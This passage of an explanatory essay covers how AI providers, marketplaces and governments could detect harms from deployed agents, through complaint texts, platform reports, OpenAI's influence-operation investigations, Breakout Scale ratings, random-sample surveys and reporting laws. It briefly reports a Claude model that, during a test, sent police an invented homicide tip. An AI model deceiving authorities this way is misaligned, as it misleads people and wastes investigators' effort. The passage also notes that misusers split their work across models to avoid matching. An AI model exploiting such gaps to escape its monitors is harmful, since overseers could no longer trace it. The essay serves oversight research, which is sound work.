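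The marketplace could contact the owner without relying on her by texting the shop's number, which is in the job text: "A worker hired through our site contacted you today. To report a problem, quote 5121." The owner could then complain even if everything the worker told him was false. But an owner who gets two hundred calls would also get two hundred texts, and a customer who is quietly comparing suppliers may not want the shop to know. The marketplace could limit the texts to jobs in which a worker visits or phones a named person or business.

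A complaint is more useful if it can get the action reversed. Chan and colleagues point out that banks already void fraudulent payments and social media companies take down posts. They expect some sellers to resist, because a shop can't easily predict demand if customers keep undoing their agents' orders. Some effects, such as the leak of a price list, can't be reversed.

### Reports from platforms to providers

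One complaint about a worker may be a misunderstanding, but a marketplace that receives forty complaints about jobs from the same account has found a pattern. It could send the agent's provider the times, the job texts, any code that identifies the agent's run, and what the complainants said happened. The provider usually has everything except the complaints already. The provider would need to tell the marketplace what it did in response, or the marketplace may stop sending reports.

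Reports help companies fix their products, but companies may hesitate to take part because reports also link their names to harm. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, which aviation uses so that the whole industry can learn from mistakes. Confidentiality does little to help a shop owner recover his losses, and Chan and colleagues think accountability will probably require some government involvement. When they wrote in 2025, several civil society groups were collecting reports of AI incidents, but no arrangement committed companies or governments to respond.

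A report can also go to the wrong provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI sometimes use different models at different stages of their work, as the operator of the matplotlib agent did. If a marketplace reports a threatening message to OpenAI and OpenAI finds no match, another company's model may have written it, or a person may have reworded it. Sending every report to every provider would make a match more likely, but would also give personal details to companies that had nothing to do with the case. A shared complaints office could first ask each provider whether its agents used the marketplace at 14:03, then send the details only to those that find a matching run.

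### Matching transcripts to public posts

A provider's investigators can search online for the text or image that an account produced, see who posted it and count the reactions, without waiting for a report. OpenAI has published investigations of this kind for two and a half years. Its October 8, 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers one covert influence operation from Russia and another from Iran. The operators used ChatGPT to write and did most of the rest themselves, but investigators could match an agent's output to online posts in the same way.

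The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI found nearly 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or syndicated between July 2025 and October 2026. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also posted batches of social media comments, which typically drew fewer than 100 likes, views or replies, many of them from the operation's own accounts.

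Waldvogel (2026), in *Periódico local de Florida publicó una columna de opinión falsa creada*, counts at least 20 outlets and describes one column published in the Port St. Joe Star, a small Florida weekly. The column carried the name Ervin Hoskins and an AI-generated photograph. The newspaper received it from PeaceVoice, an Oregon organisation that had been sending it articles for years. The editor, David Adlerstein, trusted PeaceVoice, so he didn't check who Hoskins was. PeaceVoice already banned AI writing, and its director tightened the policy after OpenAI contacted him.

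Neither organisation was likely to report an author it believed was real. OpenAI could connect the column to the operation because it knew the invented names and the column was public. A web search would not have found a private email from "Hoskins" to a member of Congress.

Matching can also uncover material that the provider's models did not write. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an earlier case in which investigators traced ChatGPT-written posts on five platforms to the website of the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community. OpenAI's models had not generated the website's articles. Of 36 articles sampled, 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name.

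An ordinary agent's public posts should be easier to find, since the transcript usually contains the address of the page. The provider's software could reopen that page a week later and check for angry replies. This check would have found the dispute over the matplotlib agent's blog post without anyone having to complain to the provider.

### What the Breakout Scale measures

OpenAI compares operations using the six categories in *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020). Ben Nimmo designed the scale for investigators who can see an operation's posts but have no reliable information about its aims. He now investigates such operations for OpenAI. The categories depend on how far the material spreads. In Category 1 it stays in one community on one platform. In Category 4 it has reached mainstream media, in Category 5 a prominent figure has amplified it, and in Category 6 it has led to a policy response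 or contains a call for violence.

The table gives OpenAI's ratings from 2026, including two campaigns linked to China that CyberScoop covered in June.

| Operation | Signs of spread | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Two campaigns linked to China | Little attention outside their own networks | 1 and 2 |
| Iranian comments | Reactions in single or double digits | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
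| Iranian articles | Nearly 100 articles in real outlets | 4 |
| Russian front organisation | Press coverage and public comments from politicians | 5 |

The ratings measure reach, so investigators don't have to measure changes in people's behaviour, which Brookings presents as an advantage. But a Category 4 rating for the Iranian articles doesn't show that any reader in Florida changed their mind about the war, and an outlet's follower count doesn't show how many people read the article.

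The scale also gives low ratings to operations that need only a small audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this criticism and cites Anthropic's 2025 call for additional measures of relationship building and integration into communities. The problem is greater for ordinary agents. An email that frightens one shop owner into paying a false invoice would get a very low rating, even though it did what the sender wanted.

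Unusually, the transcripts in the Russian case contained the operators' own claims of success, because they used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. They wrote that they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Some schools reportedly sent back photographs, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that a Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and that a Polish report prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for Bandera's supporters.

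The press coverage supports that claim, but OpenAI could not corroborate all the others. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. A monitor that believed their reports would have overestimated the operation's effects.

### Asking a random sample

Receipts, platform reports and public posts depend on somebody noticing an effect or publishing something. To estimate how often errands cause harm, a provider also has to ask people who have not complained.

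Suppose the provider chooses 200 completed shopfront errands at random and asks each owner whether anything went wrong. All 200 answer, and none reports harm. The true rate of harm may still be above zero, because the sample could have missed the harmful errands by chance. If a share *q* of all errands cause harm, the chance that 200 random errands are all harmless is (1 − *q*)²⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 1.5%, which is the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of clean replies gives nearly the same answer. If the trespass rate were 2%, as in the invented example, a sample of this size would be clean less than 2% of the time. The provider could therefore fairly conclude that the real rate was lower, as long as the owners would have known about a trespass.

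If only 100 owners answer, and again none report harm, the upper bound among those who answer rises to about 3%. The overall bound depends on what the provider assumes about the owners who don't answer.

| Owners who answer | Assumption about the rest | Calculation | Upper bound on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 200 | None needed | 3 ÷ 200 | 1.5% |
| 100 of 200 | The same risk as those who answered | 3 ÷ 100 | 3% |
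| 100 of 200 | At most one in ten suffered harm | ½ × 3% + ½ × 10% | 6.5% |
| 100 of 200 | All of them may have suffered harm | ½ × 3% + ½ × 100% | 51.5% |

The last figure assumes that the response rate is exactly half for all errands. Allowing for sampling error in that rate as well would raise the bound to about 56%. A larger sample barely helps. If the provider contacted 20,000 owners and 10,000 replied without reporting harm, the bound among those who reply would fall to 0.03%, but the overall bound would still be just over 50%.

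The provider would do better to spend the money on the owners who didn't answer. It could choose 30 of those 100 at random and send someone to see them. If all 30 answered and none reported harm, the bound for the silent half would be about 9.5%, and the overall bound would fall from 51.5% to about 6%. The combined figure depends on both halves' bounds holding, so the provider could be only about 90% confident in it.

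Owners may also give wrong answers. An owner who was at lunch when the worker climbed his gate will say in good faith that nothing happened. If only half of the owners who suffered harm would notice and mention it, the upper bound on the rate of harm, given 200 replies reporting none, rises from 1.5% to 3%.

Measuring rare harms requires very large samples. To show that fewer than one errand in 10,000 causes harm, the provider would need about 30,000 replies reporting no harm. It could sample more heavily from risky errands, such as those in which a worker calls a stranger, and give those replies less weight in the overall estimate.

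A sample of tasks also leaves out people who appear in no transcript, such as the nephew who received the forwarded email. Sampling the public instead is one way to reach them. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) includes surveys of affected populations among the ways to learn about AI's effects. Researchers might ask hardware shop owners how many strangers phoned last month to check opening hours. The owners could report the two hundred calls without knowing that agents were behind them, and providers could then check their own records for the cause.

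Follow-up burdens people who never agreed to deal with an agent. A shop owner who is tired of agents calling about his opening hours won't welcome a survey call about them. If several providers and marketplaces run their own surveys, he could hear from all of them. A shared survey organisation could contact each shop at most once a year, ask one or two questions and respect a refusal. Every refusal widens the bound, but pressing people until they answer would itself harm them.

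The survey may expose the user too, because it tells the shop that somebody was asking about it. Stein and colleagues suggest that monitors either use data people have agreed to share or analyse data in a form that protects privacy. Relying on consent would bias the sample, because a user who falsely claimed to be the landlord is unlikely to agree to a follow-up. A provider could limit the intrusion by choosing its sample on the day of each run and keeping contact details only for the chosen errands. In the hypothetical case of 10,000 errands, it would keep 200 sets of contact details past the usual deletion date.

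### Silence and false reports

People can't report an agent if they don't know anything has happened. One author listed on the International Burke Institute's website didn't know the institute was using her name until a reporter contacted her, according to Fortune (2026). The Russian operation in Latin America hired local researchers who apparently worked in good faith and did not know who employed them. They could have described their tasks accurately to an investigator, but they had no reason to contact one.

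Others know what happened but have a reason to keep quiet. A worker who reports a job before the customer approves it may lose her pay. Marketplaces could reduce this pressure by paying her before they show the customer any complaint. A customer might offer the shop owner money to tell nobody. If he accepts, he probably won't answer the survey either, so a provider should not assume that people who ignore a survey are like those who answer it.

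Reporting channels also attract false complaints. A rival could accuse the hardware shop's agent of sending abusive emails, or a worker could blame her instructions for a lie that was her own idea. AI makes it easier to produce many convincing complaints. Loosemore describes a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. People using AI filed these objections, not agents acting alone, and some may have been justified. But if reports rose as much at a complaints desk that could only just check them all, the same staff could check only one in five.

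Agents can file false reports themselves. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) links to an incident that Anthropic disclosed on October 9, in which, during a test, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

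Staff can use reference numbers as a first filter, because a complaint that quotes a valid number refers to a real run, even if the complaint itself isn't true. People also need a way to complain without a number, because the worst errands are the least likely to leave them with one. Simple text rules, like those researchers tried on RentAHuman's postings, might help staff find batches of near-identical complaints.

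Chan and colleagues suggest that tying reports to a verified identity could reduce abuse, and they ask whether reporting systems should require proof that the sender is a person. Either measure would make it harder to flood a complaints desk. But a worker who fears a customer may not want to give her name, even to the marketplace. The desk could accept anonymous reports as a reason to read a transcript and ask for a name only when someone wants compensation.

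### What a reporting law has to settle

Stein and colleagues want governments to connect incident reports with data on how people use AI, since neither shows on its own that an AI system caused a harm. They suggest starting cheaply, by having officials collect public reports of harm. Governments could then set up an ombudsman to hear citizens' complaints, require companies to report major incidents, and gather cases from the regulators of particular industries. They point to two provisions in the European Union's AI Act as it stood in 2024. Article 72 covers metrics from systems already on the market, and Article 73 covers documenting serious incidents.

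The value of any such duty depends on who has to report. A law that applies only to providers can't reveal effects they never learned about, such as the worker's lie to the shop owner. Extending it to marketplaces would bring in the complaints they receive, but would add paperwork for small marketplaces.

A reporting law also has to define which incidents companies must report. A law that covers only serious incidents will miss the paint order and most diffuse effects, since no single phone call to the shop is serious. If companies have to report every mistake, regulators will receive more reports than they can read. A law could require prompt reports of serious cases and a yearly count of minor ones, grouped by type.

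A reporting deadline can run from the event or from the company's discovery of it. Counting from discovery is fairer, because nobody can report what they don't know, but it gives a company less reason to look for incidents. In the Medicare case, a ten-day deadline from discovery would have moved OpenAI's email up by 20 days but would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. Requiring companies to search old transcripts regularly would address those 54 days.

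Stein and colleagues cite evidence from other industries that reporting can help. In healthcare, it works best when each report leads to standard corrective steps. Transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. Industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. A government that promises companies complete confidentiality may protect their business at the expense of public safety.

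The ombudsman is probably the most useful of these proposals for the shop owner, who could complain without knowing which company's agent was involved, or whether one was involved at all. If the law let the ombudsman demand records, the marketplace would have to name the provider, and providers would have to count their agents' errands to the shop, which they have little reason to do for one shopkeeper.
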